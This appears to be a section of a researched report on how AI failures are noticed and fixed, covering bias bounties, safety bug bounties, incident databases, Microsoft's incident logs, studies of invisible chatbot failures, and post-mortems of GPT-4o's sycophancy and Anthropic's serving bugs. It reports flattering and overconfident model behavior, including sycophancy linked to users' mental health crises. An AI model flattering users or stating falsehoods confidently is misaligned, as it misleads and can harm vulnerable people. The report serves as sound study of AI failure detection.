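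| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Twitter begins using the algorithm |
| September 18, 2020 | Madland posts his complaint |
| October 1, 2020 | Twitter acknowledges a potential for harm and promises more tests |
| March 2021 | Twitter starts testing uncropped photos on phones |
| May 19, 2021 | Twitter publishes evidence of bias, having stopped cropping standard photos on phones |
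| July 30 to August 6, 2021 | Twitter runs a bounty for further harms |

The algorithm had been in use for about 32 months before the complaint that made the company act, and the main repair took another eight months.

Twitter had looked for this failure before launch. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company put two faces into one image, recorded which one the algorithm selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. The company's analyses had shown no racial or gender bias.

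In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) used photos of celebrities to run 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups. Twitter's cropping algorithm chose white people over Black people about 54% of the time and women over men about 58% of the time, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An unbiased algorithm would have chosen each group half the time.

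If the true rates were the same in the first test, 200 comparisons gave Twitter only about a 20% chance of detecting the racial gap and about a 60% chance of detecting the gender gap. About 1,200 comparisons would have raised the chance of detecting the racial gap to 80%, and the extra comparisons would have taken little more than computer time. Twitter had asked the right question and had a method for answering it, but its test was probably too small.

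The test's size may not have been its only problem, because the algorithm's preference seems to depend on the photos. In a Twitter user's informal test, which used faces on a plain white background, the algorithm favored Black people. Yee and colleagues suspected that it favored high contrast, which would help lighter faces against the dark backgrounds common in their photos, but they called this explanation speculative. Even a much larger test might have given Twitter a precise but misleading result if it used the wrong photos.

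The team also tested a complaint that the algorithm focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. In samples of 100 photos per gender, the algorithm cropped away from the head in about three, usually because of a detail such as the number on a sports jersey. This happened to men too. The users' examples were real, but the samples didn't show the pattern people had inferred from them.

Twitter didn't need to settle the cause to fix the failure. Yee and colleagues recommended giving up this kind of cropping because even a perfectly balanced algorithm would decide how people appeared without asking them. Twitter began showing standard photos whole in its phone apps and letting users preview them before posting. It hadn't finished removing the algorithm elsewhere when it opened the bounty that summer.

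The bounty gave outsiders the algorithm's code and eight days to find other harms. Prizes totaled $7,000 (Tech Brew, 2021). About 32 entries arrived, most in the last hours. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the algorithm favored faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (The Next Web, 2021) reports that other entrants found it sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favored Latin script over Arabic and lighter-skinned emoji over darker ones.

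Twitter's researchers had spent months on a study that compared only Black people with white people and men with women. In just over a week, people outside the company found several problems that those comparisons didn't cover. Their evidence was weaker, and Kulynych said that his entry had plenty of limitations. He thought this was acceptable, since an early warning might keep harmful software from staying in use for years while researchers collected rigorous proof. The warning came late, because the algorithm had been in use since 2018 and Twitter was already retiring it. A bounty at launch could have been far more useful.

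### Which failures a bounty pays for

Bounty hunters tend to look for whatever the rules reward. Twitter's ordinary security bounty didn't accept reports of bias. Even during the special challenge, Twitter (2021) warned participants that it would close bias reports as "Not Applicable" if they were sent to the security program. Someone who reported the cropping problem through that program in 2019 would have had no claim to a reward.

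The special challenge had its own bias because judges gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged work on small groups. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI, objected that small groups sometimes suffer the worst harm and gave trans people as an example. The judges found that several entries with important findings scored too low to win, so they added honorable mentions at the last minute.

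Costanza-Chock also co-wrote a 2022 study with Josh Kenway, Camille François, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini on whether bounties could work for such harms. They interviewed people who run bounties and reviewed how companies had handled reports of security flaws, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). A few companies' bounties already covered more than security flaws. Rockstar Games, for example, accepted reports of systematic errors in the software that flags players for cheating.

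Kenway and colleagues found that a reward is of little use unless the company can assess reports and act on them. They also found that the company being tested typically has the right to keep a report secret. A bounty hunter who is paid for reporting a failure may therefore be unable to warn the people it affects. If the company doesn't fix the failure, there will be no public record of it.

Testers who work outside a bounty's rules can publish what they find, but they have less protection. Kenway and colleagues call for stronger protections for independent research. AI products show why these are needed, because a person testing a safeguard in good faith may send exactly the same messages as a person trying to defeat it. OpenAI could switch off account bans for a government institute it had chosen to work with, but an unknown researcher would risk a ban if the company mistook the test for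 an attack.

Secrecy causes another problem when several developers have the same flaw. After the late-2025 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. Only the government institutes received the full set. This limits the spread of dangerous material, but a developer may not learn of an attack on a competitor's model that would also work on its own. The institutes are well placed to warn it.

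In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't security flaws in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that an outsider can hijack, agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions. It excludes general jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

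A report of a hijacked agent or of stolen data qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This makes reports much easier to check. Five attempts will reproduce an attack that works half the time with about 97% probability, but staff would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one that works one time in ten. Yet a criminal could send the weaker attack to 10,000 people and succeed with about 1,000 of them. The attack CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so even that would have been close to the limit.

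The rules also favor failures that are easy to repair. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it creates a direct path to harm and the report identifies specific steps to fix it. The top reward of $7,500 is for serious, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This is sensible for a company that wants to act on the reports it pays for, but it also means that a list of paid reports would make AI failures look easier to fix than they are, because it would seldom include failures that are vague or hard to fix.

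OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws than for safety failures. In November 2026 it raised the maximum for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses, which is 23 times the top safety reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, but that total doesn't show how much went to people who found failures in AI behavior. A skilled tester who wants to earn the most will probably spend more time on servers and passwords than on how a model treats its users.

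Some people who might be harmed by AI want bounty programs to change more than their prizes. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop in which researchers asked queer participants to redesign bias bounties. The participants questioned who would own the results, what the incentives were and whether bounties worked at all. After winning Twitter's challenge, Kulynych objected that many harms come from a product doing what its designers intended, such as spreading clickbait to keep people engaged, and that a company may not regard this as a bug.

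### When reports are cheap to write

An open offer also attracts people who send in reports without checking them, and language models have made such reports much easier to produce. In July 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By October, Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes large technology companies struggling to pick out real flaws among poorly researched AI reports.

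Volunteers who maintain software that has no bounty program have had similar trouble, as Torvalds's complaint about the Linux security list shows. So rewards aren't the whole cause, though they give people another reason to submit a guess.

Too many machine-written reports can cancel out the benefit of finding flaws faster. Suppose a bounty program receives 10 reports a day and its staff can check 12. If people start sending another 20 machine-written reports a day, the backlog grows by 18 a day. After 30 days, 540 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 45 days if the staff read them in order. Someone might find a serious flaw within an hour of a model's release, and the company could still take six weeks to confirm it.

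Rejecting every machine-written report would be a poor solution, because many of the flaws that people now find with AI are real. Requiring a working demonstration helps more, since staff can run it instead of judging how convincing the report sounds. The requirement also shifts some of the work back to the sender, but it excludes ordinary users who notice a problem they can't reproduce. Even honest reports take work to manage. Tech Monitor notes that the host of a bias bounty needs a way to handle duplicates and claims it disagrees with, and should tell participants what it can change and by when.

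Another response is to rely more on people the company already trusts, and GitHub's private program is a step in that direction. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use OpenAI's models to test its defenses alongside its own staff. OpenAI also improved its public bounty at the same time, so it evidently still values reports from the public. But if more companies respond to bad reports by closing their public programs, they will lose unknown testers with unusual ideas, who are the main reason to have an open program.

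### What chosen testers and strangers each miss

Anthropic sees expert teams as better at finding complex flaws and public bounties as better at producing many varied reports. The cases here fit that description fairly well. An outsider would have struggled to do what the UK institute did with unreleased safeguards and the monitors' chain of thought. Twitter's researchers had the data and skill to test the algorithm on Arabic text or photos of people in wheelchairs, but they limited their study to race and gender.

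The variety of testers matters as much as their number. Microsoft's red team tested one model family in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that the models' English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may not carry over as well to less common languages, and that what counts as harm also depends on culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise that Singapore ran to look for bias across nine countries and languages. A small team at a company's headquarters would have difficulty covering that range, whatever access it had.

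Both methods have trouble with failures that don't look like an attack or a clear violation. If an update makes an assistant slightly worse at explaining things, a red teamer trying to extract dangerous information may not care, and a bounty hunter can't show that anything was stolen. Even when a tester senses a problem, the format may not account for it, as when some of OpenAI's testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Even if a company truthfully announces that experts tested its model for thousands of hours, readers won't know whether anyone looked for the failure that later affects them.

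Testers could report more of these failures if they spent part of their time without an assigned target and someone with the power to delay a release had to respond to their reports. The honorable mentions in Twitter's bounty did something similar on a small scale by letting judges recognise findings that their own scoring had undervalued. This approach takes more human judgment than counting successful attacks, and it would produce false alarms. Bounty staff are already overwhelmed, so opening it to the general public would be hard, and it is probably better to start with chosen testers.

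## Incident databases, service records and conversation logs

People discover many AI failures without audits, red teams or bounties. A reporter hears about a chatbot's bad advice, an alarm alerts an engineer, or a user types an annoyed reply. Records of such events cover far more failures than anyone could audit. But people mostly keep them for reasons other than measuring how long a failure lasts before somebody notices it, and the dates needed to measure that are often missing.

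### How a case gets into a public database

Three large public databases collect AI failures: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. All three depend mainly on news reports. Editors review each case in the first two by hand, while the OECD's monitor gathers articles automatically. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded the monitor partly because it is automated.

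The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where specialist investigators publish a detailed account after a plane crash so that the rest of the industry can avoid the same mistake. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents with 4,743 linked reports. The database has no investigators, so an entry holds only what journalists and other public sources had found out. Nearly all the reports were in English. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. One of them told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones no longer added anything, or when they ran out of time.

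The main fields for an incident are a date, a description, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system into use), the people allegedly harmed, and the linked reports. AIAAIC also has fields for the system's purpose and for what followed the incident, and the OECD's monitor has a longer list that includes details of the model. None of them has a field for who first noticed the failure, when the developer accepted that it was real, or when a repair took effect. The description sometimes says who found the failure, such as the hospital researchers who discovered that a commercial algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised. Readers have to piece together the dates of discovery, acceptance and repair from the linked reports.

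One date per incident isn't enough to measure how long a failure went unnoticed. In the summer of 2023, AI-generated fake nude pictures of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among students, and the school learned of them in October. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the pictures in private group chats, so someone could have noticed the harm months before the people who could respond to it knew. The time between the incident and the first article about it measures only how long the incident took to become news.

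Records are much better where an official investigator has to find out what happened. After a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, public bodies published reports detailed enough for a later study to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the database have no such reports.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of faults. The AI Incident Database had 41 entries about Tesla crashes and 44 about scams, almost all of which used deepfakes. When a criminal clones somebody's voice, the software may be working as designed, with no hidden defect to fix. Li and colleagues read 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that malicious use was a common cause. When reports left the outcome unclear, they coded the worst case. For example, a chatbot had persuaded one user to have a dog put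 down, and they assumed for their analysis that the decision was wrong.

Incident databases rarely include harm that builds up slowly. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event, and Li and colleagues expect harms that develop over months or years to be largely absent from both databases they used. Such a definition misses cases like the health-care algorithm that gave Black patients too low a priority. The algorithm affected patients for years, but reporters had no single event to describe until Obermeyer and colleagues published their analysis.

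### What happened after the incident

In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging reports that contained a public response from the developer or deployer. They hoped companies would supply the technical details missing from the news. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, spread over 48 incidents, or 5% of the total. But 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Some described what parents, victims or lawmakers had done, and others quoted a company's remark to a journalist.

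Only five were official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a company's report on a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping mall. In all five, the companies said they intended to improve, but none explained what it had learned or what it would do differently.

This may be more a weakness of the database than of the companies, since a company can publish a full account that no editor tags. In 45% of all incidents, one known organisation had both built and deployed the system, yet these made up only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the response came from an angry public. Only 48 incidents have a tagged response,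 so the percentages for that group are rough, but they do not support the idea that a failure gets a response once people know who is responsible.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) counted responses much more broadly. For each of 9,705 entries from the three databases, a language model used one news article to list every action that anyone had taken after the incident.

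| Database | Entries | Entries with no reported action |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 64 (5%) |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 260 (18%) |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 | 2,479 (35%) |

By this count, 95% of the entries in the AI Incident Database had a response, whereas Richards and colleagues found a tagged response in 5%. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The larger study counts lawsuits, police inquiries, apologies and promises to do better as actions, whoever took them. Investigations were the most common, appearing in about a third of the 6,893 classified entries. Courts or the police appeared in about a quarter. Only 3% to 4% included an open denial, though journalists seldom have anything to report when a company stays silent.

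Very little of this concerns repair. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded the responses that articles reported, but did not check whether anyone had carried them out or whether they had worked. They acknowledge that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly happen inside companies, where reporters can't see them. They also used only the first article linked to each incident, which could easily predate the repair. An entry that lists no repair may therefore describe a failure that the developer fixed soon afterward.

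A regulator's public order can help outsiders date the response to a failure. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, corrected several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. The order doesn't show how long the underlying fault had existed.

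### Microsoft's records of its own services

Companies usually keep their incident logs private, but Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had access to Microsoft's for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in generative AI services, such as the one that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and compared them with the same number from other cloud services.

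| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people in the first row were engineers as well as customers. They, rather than an automatic monitor, raised the alarm almost three times as often in generative AI services as in other services. About one in nine monitor alerts was false in generative AI services, compared with one in 26 elsewhere. A person's report was more likely to be real than a monitor's alert in generative AI services, but slightly less likely in other services.

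Chen and colleagues partly blame the newness of the services. About 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from tools built for other kinds of software. Such a monitor might send an alert when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. This can catch a service that stops answering, but it can miss bad answers because those requests don't count as failures. The researchers found, for example, that worn-out graphics chips could make a model produce gibberish, and that it was often users who reported invalid answers.

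However, in a smaller set of serious incidents that the researchers classified by hand, only 14.5% involved invalid answers or faulty content filters. Almost half involved slow or failing services, and the rest were failures to deploy a model or other resource. Most of this evidence therefore concerns breakdowns familiar to software engineers from any large website, rather than the hard-to-notice misbehavior that auditors and red teams look for.

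The last row of the table shows that Microsoft's engineers took about 1.7 times as long to bring generative AI incidents under control as other incidents. This counts against a simple version of the claim that AI failures are hard to notice but easy to fix, under which these incidents should have been slower to detect but no slower to resolve. The gap appeared at every level of severity, for every type of remedy, and whether a person or a monitor had reported the incident, so poor detection can't explain all of it. Diagnosis was part of the difficulty, because unexpected output from a model could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug in the code or a customer's misuse.

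Detection and repair are not fully separate, though, because a better monitor could speed up both. Engineers resolved incidents more quickly when a monitor had reported them, partly because an automatic alert often arrives with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. In one example, the alert listed an expired security key among the errors, so the engineers could see the cause immediately. A user's complaint that a chatbot is acting strangely includes none of this information. About 14% of human reports also went to the wrong team first and had to be reassigned, compared with 9% of monitors' alerts.

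The study can't show whether faults took longer to notice or to repair. It doesn't report how long faults existed before the alarm, define when mitigation time starts, or disclose the real units, which company policy keeps confidential. A repair time of 1.12 units would be a small part of the delay if the average fault went unnoticed for 20 units, but most of it if the fault went unnoticed for a tenth of a unit.

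Mitigating an incident also doesn't always repair its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code. They ended another 15.2% by returning to an earlier version and 22.4% with improvised steps, such as blocking a user who was getting around a limit. In a further 19.7%, the service recovered without help. These responses are sensible in an emergency, but many probably left a fault to be repaired later, so the time to a full repair may be much longer than 1.12 units. The least serious incidents stayed open longest because engineers gave them low priority, not because they were hard to notice.

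The data are also nearly three years old, and Microsoft has had time to build better monitors. Even in 2024, its engineers may have been unusually well equipped.

### Conversations in which nobody complained

Monitors and incident reports start from a sign of trouble, but researchers can also look for failures in ordinary conversations, whether or not anybody has complained. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

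The study used 100,000 conversations in English, after excluding jailbreak attempts, sexual content and immediate refusals. It found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, which it divided by how the user reacted:

| User's reaction | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Reacted, for example by correcting the model | 7,632 | 12% |

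A company that searched its logs only for complaints and corrections would miss most of these failures. But the 79% figure doesn't mean that users didn't notice 79% of the failures, and there are several reasons to treat it with care.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the model, showed frustration or repeated the request. Users who sent only one message did none of these after seeing the answer, so almost any failure in their conversations counted as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. This figure is more informative because those users replied to the model at least once.

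A user's silence is also poor evidence that they missed a failure. The most common pattern in the study was "the walkaway", in which the user stops responding although the model hasn't fully met the request. The researchers suggest that it is so common because failures lead people to abandon the conversation. If so, many of those users did notice. A person who reads a useless recipe, closes the window and looks in a cookbook has noticed the failure, but OpenAI hasn't, because nothing in the log distinguishes this person from one who got a good recipe and went off to cook.

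Another common pattern, "the confidence trap", is a much clearer example of a failure that is hard to notice. The model states something false with complete confidence, and the user accepts it without realizing anything is wrong, sometimes building on the mistake in later messages. This pattern alone was more common than failures to which users reacted openly.

Language models produced the labels. Three of them first tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted, using a short summary of those tags but not the conversation itself. As a test of the procedure, GPT-5.4 made the same classifications for a sample of 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed 94% of the time.

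The models' agreement is limited evidence that they were right, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Potts and Sudhof studied some transcripts by hand while they developed their categories, but they chose the final method because the models agreed with each other. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 86% of the time, and a measure that corrects for agreement by chance fell from 0.84 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the improvement may have come from giving both models the same summary. They agreed less on the underlying tags, with a score of 0.49 for whether a conversation contained a factual error. The 63% failure rate also suggests a demanding standard, since it includes answers that were merely inadequate, which some users may have found good enough.

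Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, which has an interest in this kind of analysis, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They present their categories as a tool for monitoring AI products, so a large number of invisible failures suits their argument. They have published their data and code, which lets others check the labels.

The ChatGPT models in WildChat are out of date, so Potts and Sudhof checked whether the results still held for newer ones. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the questions from 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most failures were still invisible, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem persists in newer models.

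The drop in failures is believable, although Claude Opus 4.6 was grading its own answers along with the others. The finding about visibility has almost no weight, because the people who had asked the questions never saw the new answers and could not object to them. Practically every failure was therefore bound to be counted as invisible. A real test would need recent conversations in which people could reply.

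### Users who push back

A user's skill also affects which failures become visible. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat that ran until July 2025. They used a language model to rate how skilfully each user worked with AI, and excluded two large groups of unusual, near-identical chats from most of the analysis.

Among the most skilled users, 22.1% of failures were invisible. Among the least skilled, 85.6% were. Yet the skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and the others in only 24%. Multiplying these rates gives a less dramatic picture than the headline percentages:

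| Per 100 conversations, rounded | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of failure | 64 | 24 |
| User reacted to the failures | 38 | 3 |
| User reacted to some and missed others | 12 | 1 |
| User showed no sign of a problem | 14 | 21 |

Skilled users let a failure pass without comment in about 26 of every 100 conversations, compared with about 21 for the least skilled. They catch far more failures, but they also encounter more because they bring harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, while the least skilled users' tasks averaged 1.5. An expert who catches most of the errors in a long piece of work may still miss one.

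The comparison is partly circular. The model rated each user's skill from the conversation itself and counted refining and questioning answers as signs of skill, but these behaviors also make a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they allowed for conversation length and task difficulty, but this doesn't remove the overlap in the definitions. A separate test of users' skill before the conversation would remove it.

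The kind of task probably matters as much as the kind of person. In the first study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, and has good reason to complain. Someone who asks about history may only be able to check the answer by looking it up, which they were hoping to avoid. AI developers who learn mainly from complaints will therefore hear much more about broken code than about confidently stated errors on subjects their users don't know.

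### Silent failures in public cases

Bajaj estimated that 53% of public AI incidents were silent, based on 19 of 36 cases. Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, so the cases were not a random sample of all incidents. Even with a random sample of 36, the plausible range for the true share would be about 37% to 68%.

The share of failures that were silent varied widely by type. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, since a server that runs out of memory produces errors within seconds. All five evaluation failures were silent, but this follows from Bajaj's definition of the type as a breakdown in the measurements themselves. Excluding those five, 14 of the remaining 31 failures (45%) were silent.

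"Silent" here also includes failures revealed by a user's complaint. According to Bajaj, for instance, developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and discussed it on forums about a week after the change. No alarm had gone off, so the case is a fair example of poor monitoring, but a weaker example of a failure that nobody could see, because ordinary users saw it.

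The detection times also don't quite fit the definition of silent failures, which are supposed to be discovered weeks or months after they begin. The median time to detection across the 36 cases was 72 hours, which would be impossible if more than half had taken weeks. In practice, the label seems to describe how people found a failure rather than how long they took, so the 53% can't be read as the share of failures that lasted a long time.

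Bajaj did all the labelling. A second engineer independently classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on every one. Nobody else checked which incidents were silent, although the count depends on that judgment.

### Failures that never reach a record

News databases, Microsoft's logs and Bajaj's list all leave out the failures that nobody has noticed, and more careful labelling can't fix that. The omission also makes measured delays shorter than the true ones. Suppose 100 faults enter AI products every year, and people notice half of them within a month and the other half after three years. Someone who starts a database and examines it after two years will find only the faults that were noticed within a month. The average delay in the records will be less than a month, although the true average is more than a year and a half. This is a serious problem for generative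 AI products because they are so recent. A fault that entered a chatbot in 2025 can appear in today's records only if somebody found it in under two years.

The public databases also lack most of the faults that engineers catch quickly. Nobody knows how many of these are missing, or how many faults that are very hard to notice. The Good-Turing method can't estimate either number because it requires a random sample, and the databases' editors choose cases from the news.

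Reading ordinary conversations comes closest to solving this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. It can find users who gave up or believed a false answer. But the reader, whether human or machine, can find only failures that are recognisable within a single conversation. If an assistant gave slightly worse medical advice to people with foreign names, every transcript could look fine, and someone would have to think of comparing them to notice the difference.

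## Post-mortems of faults that users noticed first

Developers' post-mortems give many of the dates that incident databases lack. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of four episodes between April 2025 and April 2026 in which their assistants got worse or began behaving oddly. Users noticed most of the eight separate faults involved before the developer accepted that anything was wrong, so the accounts are a good record of how long a failure can last after somebody has noticed it.

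### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one asked, in deliberately bad spelling, how their intelligence compared with other people's, ChatGPT estimated their IQ at 130 to 145, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become ‘annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also made ChatGPT more likely to confirm people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

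That same Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with a user who had called the model "very yes-man like" and said he would fix it. By Sunday the company had concluded that the update was unacceptable, and engineers could fix it without first finding the cause. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

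The update had done well on OpenAI's stored sets of questions and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other people's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that users in this trial were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but no release test measured it, a blindness that was incidental in Bajaj's terms.

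The trial was also biased toward flattery, so a bigger one would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so if a company trains a model on users' approval and then tests it by measuring their approval, both the training and the test will reward flattery.

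Before the release, expert testers at OpenAI reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company decided that the good scores outweighed their impressions. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, people at the company had already identified the problem, but nobody with the power to stop the release took it seriously.

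It is also unclear when the failure began. eWeek traced it to an earlier GPT-4o update, on March 27, and Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in math, science and coding.

In March, Altman and other OpenAI executives received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. It released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

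The extra flattery from the April update lasted about five days, but ChatGPT's broader tendency to flatter users lasted more than four months, mostly after Altman had publicly acknowledged it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a reason not to treat the rollback of the update as the end of the failure, although they don't establish what any one version of the model caused.

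### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reported that its answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the reports were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. It found three unrelated bugs in the software that runs its models (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

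One bug wrongly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests from August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower a test's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, and confirming a drop that small takes tens of thousands of questions. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted, because people send many messages. If each message has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted.

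The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. One programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing unusual. Among requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% were misrouted. As a result, accurate reports from different users contradicted each other.

A change made on August 25 introduced another bug, which sometimes made the model produce words that should have been extremely unlikely. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic undid the change on September 2 and has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters to its release process.

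The last bug was much harder to explain. A language model writes each word by calculating a probability for every candidate and picking at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely word when running on Google's AI chips, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they thought they had found the underlying cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround.

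The workaround had hidden a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic found that the errors depended on apparently irrelevant details, such as which operations had run just before or whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same question could work perfectly once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It later noticed that users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, and undid the change there on September 12. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution.

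The permanent fix was simpler than the diagnosis. Engineers found that an exact method was no longer too slow to use and switched to it, with a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed these faults because the tests weren't sensitive enough and because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, a programming assistant that writes a faulty line may see the error message, correct the line and pass the test, but the user still has a slower and more irritating session. The software engineer Mike Hearn offered a less flattering explanation, the apparent absence of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

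Diagnosis was slow partly because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often couldn't see the exchanges that had gone wrong. Looser rules would have helped them, but would have reduced privacy for every user whose conversations were fine. Anthropic also saw complaints jump on August 29 but didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change in traffic, because such changes were routine.

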